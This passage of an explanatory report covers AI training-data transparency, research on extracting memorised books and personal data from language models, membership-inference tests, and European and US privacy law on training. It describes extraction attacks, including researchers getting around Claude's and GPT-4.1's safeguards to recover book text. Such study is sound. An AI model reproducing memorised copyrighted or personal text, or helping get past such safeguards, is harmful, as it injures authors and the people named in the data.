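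CommonPool's compilers supplied a tool that blurs faces, but Hong and colleagues estimate that it missed at least 100 million faces. The compilers intended the dataset for academic research only, yet released it under a licence that allows commercial use. That licence covers only their table of links and captions, so it gives no rights in the pictures and does not show that the people in them consented.

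Removing something from such a dataset is difficult even for someone who knows it is there. The team traced one Social Security number to a military document posted on a social media account in the owner's name. The crawler had found the document on a second site that copied it, so deleting the original post would not have helped. When a person found their medical records in LAION-5B, an earlier dataset of the same kind, one of its creators replied that the site hosting the images was responsible.

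### Datasheets

In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset should come with a datasheet, a set of standard questions about why its creators made it, what it contains, how they collected it and who may use it. Few commercial developers have been as frank as Biderman and colleagues, who reported in the Pile's datasheet that the people concerned had not been notified and could not withdraw consent, and that no one had assessed the effects on them.

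The datasheet also shows how hard such a record is to complete. It is dated January 2022, a year after the Pile's release. It gives the collection method for the film subtitles as unknown and refers readers to Presser for Books3. Two entries have blanks in place of dates. The answer on whether individuals could be identified from the data is "Not applicable", although the corpus includes Enron employees' emails.

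A datasheet written after a corpus is assembled can only record what somebody remembers. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends logging the information during the work instead. For each component of a corpus, the developer would record the source, the collection method, the licence, every filtering step, and who approved any exception for a doubtful source. The developer could then trace a complaint about one book to the decision to include it. The Allen Institute's published records for its Olmo models come close to this on the technical side.

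### From GPT-3 to GPT-4: developers stop listing their sources

OpenAI's 2020 GPT-3 paper still listed the model's training datasets. According to Dodge and colleagues' summary, filtered Common Crawl pages made up 60% of the training data, an expanded WebText 22%, two book collections 8% each, and Wikipedia 3%. The Common Crawl portion came from 41 monthly snapshots, which OpenAI had filtered from 45 terabytes of compressed text down to 570 gigabytes. OpenAI called the book collections Books1 and Books2 and did not say where they came from.

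In its March 2023 GPT-4 report, OpenAI disclosed only that it had used publicly available data, such as internet data, and data licensed from third parties. It named no sources and gave no proportions, citing competition and safety. Mahari and colleagues attribute the wider trend toward less disclosure partly to the work of tracing so many sources and partly to growing copyright scrutiny. A developer that discloses training on Books3, for example, gives writers whose books are in that dataset evidence for a lawsuit.

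Companies that let people download their models have also become less open. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) scored the documentation of 41 model releases against 24 disclosure requirements. ChatGPT assigned the initial scores and both authors checked every one, although the second checker could see the first one's decisions. Disclosure fell in 11 of 24 comparisons between a release and the previous one in the same model family, and rose in six. Meta's first Llama report named its data sources and gave the share of each, but its later reports gave only broad categories. The score for DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, fell from six points to three over successive releases.

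Developers disclosed how much data they had used more often than where they got it. Of the 27 releases whose developers shared downloadable weights but little or none of the training data, 23 met the requirement to disclose the size of the corpus, and only five met the requirement to disclose how the developer acquired it. Developers that also shared their data or the means to rebuild it averaged 16 points, compared with five for those that did not. A company with a low score may still keep good records that it does not publish.

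The study did not cover closed chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and nobody can audit their corpora the way Dodge and colleagues audited C4. Outsiders know about these corpora mainly from leaks and from internal documents that companies have had to hand over in lawsuits. Those documents are better evidence than a company's own summary, but they cover only what the parties chose to litigate. For example, novelists' lawyers ask about LibGen but have no reason to ask how many résumés the company copied.

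## From 2021: experiments that test what a model was trained on

A novelist who suspects that a developer's secret training corpus includes her book can still test the finished model. She can try extraction, which means getting the model to output text it has memorised, or membership inference, a statistical test of whether a given text was in the corpus. Most membership inference tests look at the probability the model assigns to the text, on the theory that training on a text raises its probability. Extraction gives much stronger evidence, but it works only on memorised text, and models memorise only part of their training data.

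### Early extraction from GPT-2 and ChatGPT

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) recovered hundreds of word-for-word passages of training data from OpenAI's GPT-2 in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, which they presented at a security conference in 2021. The passages included names, phone numbers, email addresses, chat logs and code. Each came from a single training document, so the model could memorise text that was not widespread on the web. Larger models were more vulnerable to this extraction than smaller ones.

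Chatbots can also be made to reproduce their training data. For *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), researchers spent $200 on queries to ChatGPT and obtained more than 10,000 different memorised passages. Some were boilerplate, such as copyright headers and alphabetical lists of countries, but others included personal details of dozens of people, paragraphs from novels and the whole of Poe's "The Raven".

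Both experiments showed that models memorise, but they would not help a novelist much. A copyright claim concerns a particular book, and the researchers had collected whatever memorised text the models produced rather than testing for a chosen work.

### The probability of a passage

To test a particular text, researchers usually take 100 tokens of it, give the model the first 50 as a prompt and check whether it continues with exactly the next 50. A single attempt can mislead, because chatbot software normally picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, and the same prompt can produce different answers. A better measure is the probability of the exact continuation, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

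p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Here p₁ is the probability that the model gives to the passage's first token after the prompt, p₂ is the probability it gives to the second token after the prompt and the first token, and so on. If each of the 50 tokens has a probability of 0.986, then p is 0.986⁵⁰, or about 0.49, and the model will produce the passage in roughly half of attempts. Anyone who has the model's weights can calculate p by running the passage through the model once.

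A user can also keep trying. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Probability of each token | Chance of all 50 tokens in one attempt | At least once in 10 attempts | At least once in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.986 | 49% | 99.9% | Almost certain |
| 0.9 | 0.5% | 5% | 99.4% |
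| 0.871 | 0.1% | 1% | 63% |
| 0.5 | About 1 in 10¹⁵ | About 1 in 10¹⁴ | About 1 in 10¹² |

The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a small drop in each one makes the passage much less probable. In ordinary prose many words could plausibly come next, so a model rarely gives 50 tokens in a row high probabilities unless it has memorised them.

### Some books almost entirely, most hardly at all

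*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025, revised July 2026) measured these probabilities for 200 books from Books3, using 14 models whose weights anyone can download. The researchers drew half the books at random and chose the rest by hand, including bestsellers and works by authors who were suing Meta. They moved a 100-token window along each book ten characters at a time, which gave about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*. They then calculated how much of each book lay in passages that a model would reproduce with at least a given probability.

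The table compares *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors suing Meta. Developers had trained all three models on Books3, which contains both books.

| Model | *Harry Potter*, at 1% or more | *Harry Potter*, at 50% or more | *Sandman Slim*, at 1% or more | *Sandman Slim*, at 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B (Meta) | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.38% | 0.12% |
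| Llama 1 65B (Meta) | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B (EleutherAI) | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% | 0.26% |

As with *Sandman Slim*, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised little of most of the 200 books. On average, it had memorised only about 0.6% of the passages in Books3, but effectively all of *1984*. The team could extract about 49% of *The Alchemist* from Llama 3.1 70B, but only 6% from a similarly sized model by the Chinese company Alibaba and 4% from one by DeepSeek. Models tend to memorise popular books most, probably because the web has many copies of them and quotations from them, though nobody fully understands why a model memorises one text and not another.

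Cooper and colleagues also tried to extract a whole book at once. They gave Llama 3.1 70B the first few words of *Harry Potter*, had the software search for the most probable continuation, and supplied the next chapter heading whenever the model stopped at the end of a chapter. This produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, which scored 0.992 on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match.

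To check that the model was not simply good at guessing, the team ran the same test on novels published in 2025, after Meta had trained the model. In one novel, every passage had less than a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of appearing in the model's output, except the copyright notice and some well-known quotations.

Commercial chatbots are harder to test because their makers keep the weights private and add safeguards against reciting books. For *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave four chatbots the opening of a book and then repeatedly asked for more. They counted only stretches of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly and came in the right order. In August and September 2025 they recovered these shares of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

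- 95.8% from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet
- 76.8% from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro
- 70.3% from xAI's Grok 3
- 4.0% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which stopped after the first chapter

The percentages can't be used to rank the chatbots, because the settings differed and each figure comes from a single run. The researchers first had to get around the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1, while a plain request to continue the book was enough to start extracting text from Gemini and Grok. They tried 13 books, and most runs recovered 10% or less, although Claude also produced nearly all of *1984*. Extraction failed on every chatbot for a novel from July 2025, which none of the developers could have used for training.

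These results weaken any comparison with Google Books, where the plaintiffs' researchers recovered less than 16% of any book. The *Harry Potter* run on Gemini cost $2.44. The companies have since released newer models, for which the figures may be quite different.

### Memorised or merely predictable

An exact match proves little if it is short. A model that has never seen a sentence beginning "The committee will meet again on the first Monday of" has a good chance of finishing it correctly. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how often this happens, using a model from the Allen Institute whose corpus is public. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the corpus and 5,000 from entries dated after its cutoff, which the model should not have seen. When asked for the next ten tokens, the model got 7.5% of the training passages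 exactly right and about 1.8% of the later ones. For 50 tokens the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the second figure came from a single passage that turned out to have been in the training data.

The same team compared books in Books3 with later books by the same authors. For example, they paired *The Hunger Games* with *Sunrise on the Reaping*, which Suzanne Collins published after Meta had trained Llama 3.1. After removing quotations from older works, the researchers used the most probable passage in the later book to set a limit on how probable a passage could be through predictability alone. For *The Da Vinci Code*, that limit was about 10⁻²¹, and passages with higher probabilities made up 68.5% of the novel.

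By this measure, Llama 3.1 70B has memorised most of *The Da Vinci Code*, but nobody could extract most of it by repeated sampling. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to have a 95% chance of appearing. At a thousand attempts a second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. The researchers calculated that a user making up to 100,000 attempts per passage could extract only 12.3% of the book word for word.

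### Whether a model holds copies

The experiments support the Copyright Office's view that whether a model contains a copy depends on the model and the work. Llama's weights must contain the information needed to reproduce *Harry Potter*, though not as a file, because a prompt of a few words cannot supply the other 300 pages. The AI companies' claim that models contain only statistical correlations is close to the truth for *Sandman Slim*.

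In their study of the 200 books, Cooper and colleagues point out that if such a model is legally a copy of a book or a derivative work (courts have since disagreed on this), every download of an open-weight model might count as distributing the book. But they doubt that people will use models to pirate novels when there are easier ways. They also think their results make class actions over memorisation difficult, because a model may have memorised J. K. Rowling's book but not Kadrey's.

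The effort needed to extract text may also matter. A developer looks more at fault if a simple request produces a chapter than if a plaintiff's lawyer needed thousands of prompts to get it. But a chatbot has many users. If a million of them entered the same opening and the model had a 0.1% chance of continuing it word for word, about a thousand would receive the passage. Sag cites the revised study in the part of his brief about outputs under realistic conditions.

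### Why membership inference is weak evidence

Since models memorise so few books, most authors would need a test that works without extraction. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tried five membership tests on the Pythia models. EleutherAI had trained these models on the Pile but held some of its text back, so the researchers knew which texts the models had been trained on. They scored each test by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random text the model was trained on above a random text it was not trained on. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. No test scored above 0.6, except on computer code from GitHub.

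Developers typically train on a huge corpus only about once, so a single text leaves little trace. Text outside the training data also often overlaps with text in it. Nearly a third of the seven-word sequences in the Wikipedia passages that EleutherAI held back also appeared in the training data. Some earlier studies reported much better results, but they compared older training texts with newer texts outside the training data, and Duan and colleagues suggest that the tests were detecting the difference in date.

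Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tried a stronger test under nearly ideal conditions in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained more than 4,000 small models on different random selections from C4, so that they could compare models that had trained on a given text with models that had not. Under normal training conditions the AUC still stayed below 0.7. In one experiment, 287 of the 1,000 texts that the test marked most strongly as training data were not training data, so an author relying on that test would have a more than one-in-four chance of accusing the developer wrongly. An outsider could not run the test on a commercial chatbot, because it requires training many comparable models.

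*Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) found that membership inference can work on language models when it combines evidence from many documents. This might help a newspaper with a large archive but would not help a pupil with one poem.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) raise a more basic objection in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*. To persuade a judge, a writer has to show that her test would rarely give a positive result for a model that wasn't trained on her text. She therefore needs to know how the same model would have behaved without her text, but nobody outside the company can retrain it. Articles from after the training cutoff are a poor basis for comparison because they cover different events. Unpublished drafts are also unreliable for comparison, even though the developer cannot have trained on them,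 because publication itself affects the results.

In their example, Rowling picked her hero's name at random and might equally have called him Leo Osborne. A developer removes every line of the books from its corpus but keeps Wikipedia, reviews and fan sites. The model will still assign a far higher probability to the published text than to a version about Leo Osborne, so the test will wrongly indicate that the developer used the books. The same problem affects authors who offer a chatbot's summary of their book as proof, because the model may have learned the plot from a review.

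This objection also applies in principle to the paired books, since a later novel by the same author is not a perfect stand-in for the earlier one. But the margins there are much larger than in membership tests. When Cooper and colleagues raised the required probability 100,000-fold, 55.6% of *The Da Vinci Code* still passed.

### Planted markers

Zhang and colleagues propose that publishers create the missing comparison in advance. The Cork newspaper could add a random nine-digit number to the hidden code of its hospital article as a marker. Later, it would rank that number among the billion it could have chosen, according to the probability the model assigns to each. If the developer never used the page, the true number is no more likely than any other to rank near the top. The chance of a false accusation is at most k/N, where N is the number of possible markers and the test accepts only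 the top k. Accepting only the top ten million of a billion limits that chance to 1%.

The difficulty is getting the model to memorise the marker. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, planted invented text in books and trained a model on them. They could detect long sequences repeated many times, but only with an AUC of 0.75. Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, tested BLOOM, a large open model, on random-looking codes that were already in its training data. They could reliably detect a code if it occurred at least 90 times. A developer's filters may also delete such markers as duplicates or gibberish.

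*Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (2025) suggests planting invented facts in ordinary prose, which filters are less likely to catch. The publisher can then test for them by asking the chatbot, without needing the token probabilities that companies often hide. But a newspaper might reasonably hesitate to print false facts. Markers also can't help writers whose books are in Books3, because those books were in circulation long before anyone thought of planting markers.

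### Searching an open corpus

If a developer publishes its training corpus, people can search it directly instead of inferring what it contains. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that compares the output of the Allen Institute's models with trillions of training tokens. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, the tool splits an answer into tokens and uses an index to find the longest passage starting at each word that also appears verbatim in the corpus. It then discards any match contained in a longer one. For an answer about Celine Dion, the matches include "Her career took off when she won the 1988".

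A match like that shows that the words occur in the corpus, but the model might have produced such a common phrase anyway, and several documents may contain it. The tool also misses altered text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that renaming the variables in pieces of code broke the exact matches into fragments. After the renaming, OLMoTrace was much worse than a rival method at finding the true source of pieces longer than 15 tokens.

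### What each method could prove in a dispute

When a model produces a long, distinctive passage from a short prompt, that is convincing evidence that the passage was in its training data, but not of where the developer got it. *Harry Potter* could have come from Books3, another shadow library, a fan's website or a purchased copy, so showing that the copy was pirated still requires the company's records. A famous quotation is weaker evidence that a model was trained on a particular book, because the quotation also appears elsewhere. Microsoft's Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books, could still reproduce lines from the Bible and from a Barack Obama speech that one such book quotes.

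A court can get an actual error rate from a planted marker, provided the publisher chose the marker at random and recorded the choice. Membership tests on ordinary text can't supply that rate, and at most they give an author grounds for asking to see the training corpus.

Failure to extract a text from a model is not evidence that the developer left it out of the training data. *Sandman Slim* was in Llama's corpus and is almost impossible to extract. Of the 713 texts that Hayes and colleagues' test correctly identified as training data, the easiest to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. Prompt length also affects how much text can be extracted. Researchers could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. A chatbot's safeguards may also block text that the model has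 memorised. To prove it never used a book, a developer will have to let others inspect its corpus or produce reliable records of what went into it.

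## From 2023: personal data and the legal basis for training on it

In March 2023 a software fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, opened an investigation, and on 30 March it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The leak prompted the investigation, but the Garante's objections went beyond it. In *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (2023), Liguori and Foco list four. OpenAI had not told people it was collecting their data, and it had no proper legal basis for training on it. ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people. Nothing kept out children under 13, although OpenAI's terms excluded them. The first three objections also concerned people who had never used ChatGPT.

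### Italy's case against OpenAI

OpenAI blocked Italian users and started negotiating. The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI had to explain its training to the public and give people a way to object, whether or not they used ChatGPT. It had to correct false statements about them or, if that was technically impossible, erase their data. It also had to stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data and rely instead on either consent or legitimate interests, which requires weighing the company's interest against people's rights.

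OpenAI chose legitimate interests as its legal basis. By 28 April it had published a privacy notice, a form for objecting and requesting deletion, an opt-out for users and a page asking for their date of birth, according to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). OpenAI said it was still researching how to correct errors, but that people could send requests by email or through the same form. ChatGPT then returned to Italy. The Cross-Border Data Forum considers these changes a real success for the regulator because, within weeks, they altered a product with hundreds of millions of users.

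After further investigation, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024 for five violations. One was failing to show that it had identified a legal basis for training before it began processing personal data. The company's first draft of a privacy risk assessment was dated 24 February 2023, nearly three months after ChatGPT's launch.

On 18 March 2026 a Rome court annulled the decision because the wrong regulator had made it. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, a company with an establishment in the EU answers mainly to the regulator of the country where it is established. OpenAI had no EU establishment when ChatGPT launched, so any national authority could act. But in February 2024, a few weeks after the Garante had opened formal proceedings, the Irish regulator recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations completed before that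 date, but the Tribunale di Roma (2026), relying on an earlier EDPB opinion, held that a pending case must move to the new lead regulator unless the first regulator has already made its final decision.

The judge never reached OpenAI's other objections, so the ruling does not show that the training was lawful. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* cites legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga making the same point. The judge had a sensible reason for using the date of the final decision, since that date is easier to establish than whether a violation has ended. But the rule lets a company change its regulator mid-case by opening an office. Three years after the order, the Italian courts had still not decided whether OpenAI could train on Italians' data.

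### Why developers rarely rely on consent

Web crawlers collect people's names with no way to get their consent. Under the GDPR, consent must also be informed and specific, and people must be able to withdraw it as easily as they gave it. A developer that relied on consent would have to handle withdrawals for as long as it used the data, and nobody knows an efficient way to remove one person's data from a trained model. Developers cannot rely on a contract for web data either, because the people on a crawled page have not signed one with them.

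The remaining legal basis is legitimate interests. The Irish regulator reported that national authorities had no common position on how this basis applied to AI, and the EDPB responded with Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024. A developer has to pass a three-step test.

### Purpose

The developer must name an interest that is lawful, clearly stated and real. Developing a chatbot to assist users can qualify, but an interest in collecting text that may prove useful would be too vague.

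In a footnote, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) lists intellectual property rights and the 2019 copyright directive among the laws that may bear on whether a developer's interest in processing personal data is lawful. A developer that took its books from a shadow library might therefore lose its legal basis under privacy law because it violated copyright.

### Necessity

Processing personal data must serve the purpose, and there must be no less intrusive way to achieve it. If a model trained without personal data would achieve the purpose, using personal data is unnecessary. Regulators should also ask whether the amount of personal data is proportionate.

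Developers are probably right that a chatbot needs enormous amounts of text and that no filter can find every name in it, but that does not justify keeping everything. The Olmo team removed bank statements while keeping conference papers. The EDPB also suggests replacing real names and email addresses with invented ones, because learning how language works rarely depends on who a sentence is about. A developer could not do this everywhere, since users expect a chatbot to know who wrote *Beloved*.

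### Balancing

The last step is to weigh the developer's interest against the interests and rights of the people in the data. The EDPB tells regulators to consider how private the information is, how much of it there is and whether it concerns children. They should also consider what people could reasonably have expected, which depends on things like the website's privacy settings, any relationship with the developer, and whether people know the information is online. A line in the developer's privacy policy is not enough on its own to show that people could have expected their data to be used.

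The Cork newspaper's page shows why this is difficult when a crawler collects the data. The nurse took part in a public dispute, so she could expect strangers to read about it, though not that a developer would train a chatbot on it. The woman whose brother described her hospital treatment published nothing and may not know that his comment exists. A developer's interest might outweigh the nurse's objection but not the sister's, yet the crawler copies both women's data in the same file.

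If the balance seems to favour the people in the data, the developer can add safeguards. The EDPB's examples include:

- leaving a gap between collecting the data and training on it, so that people have time to object
- letting people opt out without giving a reason
- skipping websites that use robots.txt or a similar signal to refuse scraping for AI
- keeping a list of people who do not want their data collected from particular sites

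Measures that the GDPR already requires do not count as extra safeguards.

The opinion doesn't specify how much weight each of these factors should get. In *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, Jameson, Kowalczuk-Pakula and colleagues, lawyers who advise companies, welcome the confirmation that legitimate interests can be a legal basis for AI training but say businesses had hoped for more practical answers. Their complaint is fair, because two regulators could follow the opinion faithfully and reach opposite conclusions about the same developer.

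### When a model counts as anonymous

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, so a developer whose model is anonymous can run it without a legal basis for the personal data in its training corpus. For a model to count as anonymous, the EDPB requires an insignificant chance, for every person in the training data, that someone could extract their personal data directly from the model or get it from the model's answers, whether or not the user is trying to. Regulators must consider all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use.

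Few large chatbots could meet this standard. Researchers have obtained names and phone numbers from GPT-2 and ChatGPT, and one memorised phone number would seem to be enough to fail. Passing an extraction test proves only that the model resists that kind of attack. The EDPB also says that a model designed to supply personal data from its training when asked about a particular person cannot be anonymous. It is debatable how far this covers a general chatbot that answers questions about politicians.

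Hamburg's data-protection authority took nearly the opposite view in a July 2024 discussion paper. It argued that a language model stores no personal data, because training breaks text into tokens and keeps only the statistical relations between them. On that view, people have rights over a chatbot's inputs and outputs but not over the model itself. The extraction experiments count against this as a general rule, since a model that can output a person's contact details must store them in some form. The argument is more persuasive for the many people whom a model cannot be made to mention.

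### If the training was unlawful

A regulator that finds that a developer trained a model unlawfully can fine the developer, restrict the processing or order it to erase the data concerned. If erasing part of the dataset is impossible, the regulator can order the developer to delete the whole dataset or the model, provided this is proportionate. It may consider whether the developer could retrain the model instead.

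The effect of the earlier violation on later use of the model depends on whether the model still contains personal data and on who is using it. If the original developer runs a model that contains such data, the violation counts against it when a regulator judges whether running the model is lawful. A different company that deploys the model is expected to have checked where the data came from, and it cannot claim it did not know if a court or regulator has already found a violation. If the developer has made the model truly anonymous, the EDPB considers that the violation does not affect its later use.

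That last rule is logical, since the GDPR covers only personal data. But it means a developer could train a model unlawfully, anonymise it and keep the benefit, though the developer would still risk a penalty for the training. National law may be stricter. The EDPB points to an Italian provision that forbids using data processed in breach of data-protection rules.

### Meta's training on Facebook and Instagram posts

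Meta's use of its own users' posts was a clearer case for European regulators and courts than web scraping, because Meta knew who its users were and could have asked for their consent. In 2024 it announced that it would train its models on public posts by adults in the EU, with legitimate interests as its legal basis. The privacy group noyb, founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, filed complaints in 11 countries that June. Meta paused the plan within days, after talks with the Irish Data Protection Commission, its lead regulator in the EU.

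In April 2025, Meta announced a revised plan to train on adults' public posts and comments and on people's questions to its chatbot, but not on private messages between friends. Users received a notice linking to an objection form, and Meta promised to honour every objection. People who wanted to keep all their old posts out had to object before 27 May. They could also make their posts private.

The Irish regulator did not stop the plan. In May 2025 it said Meta had acted on its recommendations by improving its notices, simplifying the form, giving people longer to respond and adding filters. It also asked Meta to report by October on how well the safeguards were working.

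noyb sent Meta a formal demand to stop and threatened to go to court. It argued that Meta could simply ask users and train on the posts of those who agreed, so taking everyone else's posts was unnecessary. It also argued that people who wrote on Facebook years before chatbots existed could not have expected this use. On expectations noyb had the better of the argument, at least for old posts. On necessity the answer depends on whether a model trained only on volunteers' posts would be as good, and the volunteers might differ from other users in dialect, age or interests.

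A German consumer organisation, the Verbraucherzentrale NRW, asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an urgent injunction. The court refused on 23 May 2025, four days before Meta's training was due to start. It accepted that building an AI model was a legitimate purpose and found no equally effective alternative, because training needs large amounts of data that Meta could not anonymise completely. In the balancing step, the judges gave weight to the objection form, to Meta's removal of direct identifiers such as names and email addresses, and to the fact that search engines could already find the posts. They also rejected a claim under the EU's Digital Markets Act that Meta was unlawfully combining data from two services, because they found that Meta was not linking one person's Facebook and Instagram data.

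Because the proceedings were urgent, the court made only a summary assessment, and the judges might have decided differently after a full trial. The ruling could not be appealed, but it does not bind courts elsewhere in the EU. It also helps Meta more than OpenAI, because Meta could notify its users and let them object first, while a company that scrapes the web usually has no way to reach the people whose data it collects.

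### Sensitive data and people without accounts

The hardest legal problem concerns what the GDPR calls special categories of data, including data about health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. Developers cannot rely on legitimate interests alone to process this data. They also need one of a short list of exceptions, the most promising of which covers data that the person has "manifestly made public".

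Opinion 28/2024 leaves this subject out, but it quotes two passages unfavorable to developers from a 2023 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice in a case involving Meta. Under the first, if a company collects a mixed set of data in bulk and cannot separate the items when it collects them, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban unless an exception applies. Under the second, people make information manifestly public only if they intended, by a clear affirmative act, to make it accessible to everyone.

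A literal reading of the judgment would make almost any large crawl unlawful. The man in Cork cannot meet the test on his sister's behalf, though a man who writes publicly about his own depression has probably met it for himself. Critics of AI training say the law intends this result. They argue that special categories have stronger protection because leaks about them do the most harm, and that a company cannot escape the rule by collecting more than it can check. Developers answer that they are not looking for anyone's diagnosis and that the same reading would make search engines illegal.

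The Cologne court largely accepted the developers' answer. It treated what users posted publicly about themselves as manifestly public. For details about other people, it drew on an earlier EU ruling that a search engine operator's duty arises when the affected person asks for removal. The comparison is imperfect because someone can search for her own name, find a link and ask the search engine to remove it, but she cannot look through Meta's training corpus.

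People without accounts are in the weakest position. They received no notice in the app, and Meta itself explained that it might still process information about people who objected or did not use its services, for example if another user mentioned them in a public post. Meta can say that it removes direct identifiers, which lowers the risk that a model will learn anything about them, but a description such as "the only midwife on the island" still identifies a person without naming her.

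### Access, correction and erasure in a trained model

The GDPR entitles people to see the data a company holds about them, to have errors corrected and, in some circumstances, to have data deleted. They can also object to processing based on legitimate interests, and the company must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds to continue. A shop can honour these rights by finding the customer's record and editing it, but a model usually has no such records. The EDPB describes its parameters as representing probabilistic relationships between the data, so an engineer cannot look up the nurse and read out what the weights contain about her.

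To answer an access request, a developer can search its corpus for the person's name. The search returns everyone with that name and misses anyone the text describes without naming, such as a person mentioned only as someone's sister in Cork. Correction is harder, because a false statement may not appear in any document and the model may have produced it by combining facts about different people. In a complaint filed in April 2024, noyb described a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date, and could not block it without also blocking other information about him.

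Developers have several substitutes for erasure:

| Measure | What it does | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting the text from the corpus | Keeps it out of models trained later | Existing models, and copies on other sites that a crawler may find again |
| Retraining from scratch | Produces a model that never saw the text | Very high costs if repeated for each request |
| Unlearning | Adjusts the weights to suppress the information | Doubt about whether a different prompt would bring it back |
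| Output filter | Blocks the information before the user sees it | The information in the weights |

Most companies rely on filters and on cleaning the data for the next model. A filter may be enough for someone who only wants a chatbot to stop repeating her address, but it doesn't help if the developer has released the weights, because anyone who downloads them can run the model without the filter. The EDPB lists filters and techniques that "attempt to remove or suppress personal data" among its possible safeguards, but it does not say that they satisfy a valid request for erasure. The surest time to object is before training, so it matters a great deal whether people hear about the training in time.

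### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding provisions on AI training to the GDPR. The change is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that also covers cookies and data sharing. The package is meant to cut businesses' compliance costs, as Rijo explains in *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (2026). The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, announced its own version on 21 October 2026 (*Digital rulebook*, 2026).

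According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German explainer, the Council's text would expressly allow companies to process personal data without consent, on the basis of legitimate interests, when they develop or operate an AI model. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council kept the GDPR's existing definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to narrow.

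None of this is law yet. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and the three institutions must then agree on a text. In early October the political groups in Parliament were still far from agreement, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026).

Campaigners call the clause a blanket permission, and noyb, in *AI*, a statement on the Council's vote, calls it "digital expropriation" of Europeans. That would be an exaggeration if the balancing step survives, as it did in the Commission's proposal, which also gave people an unconditional right to object. Developers already rely on legitimate interests, so the clause would mainly settle whether they may. The Commission's proposal on sensitive data would change more, because it would allow sensitive details to remain in a corpus if the developer had tried to keep them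 out. The developer would have to delete any it found or, if that took disproportionate effort, keep them out of the model's answers. This would replace the ban on mixed datasets with a duty to take precautions, making web scraping much easier to defend.

### The United States

Congress has never passed a general privacy law like the GDPR, so a company in the United States needs no legal basis before it processes personal data. It may do so unless a statute forbids it, and most federal privacy statutes cover a single sector or group, such as medical providers or young children. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive people about their data. In 2021 it made the photo app Everalbum delete face-recognition models built from users' pictures, but that case depended on what the company had told its users.

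About twenty states have general privacy laws, which typically exempt public information. California's Consumer Privacy Act excludes information from government records and information that a business reasonably believes was lawfully made public by the person or by widely distributed media. It also excludes what someone disclosed to another person without restricting the audience. Virginia's law has a similar exemption. If the hospital were in Sacramento instead of Cork, the newspaper report about the nurse would almost certainly fall outside the Californian law, and her brother's public comment about her might too. In Europe, that comment is among the hardest items on the page to justify.

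The exemption for public information does not cover a post that only friends can see, or stolen medical records that a hacker puts online. Even when the law applies, California's right to deletion covers only information that the business collected from the person making the request, so it does little for someone whose details came from a web crawl.

Since January 2025, California's statute has provided that personal information can exist in an AI system capable of outputting it, which goes further than the EDPB's position. A company there therefore cannot argue that a model's weights are merely numbers. Lawfully public information remains exempt even when it is in an AI system.

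## From 2023: websites refuse AI crawlers, and what refusal achieves

The people named on a web page can rarely act before a developer trains on it, but the website's owner can do so by editing the site's robots.txt file. Owners have used these files since 1994, mostly to steer search engines away from useless pages. In summer 2023 OpenAI announced GPTBot, a crawler that owners could refuse by name, and refusals of AI crawlers rose steeply within months.

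### How robots.txt works

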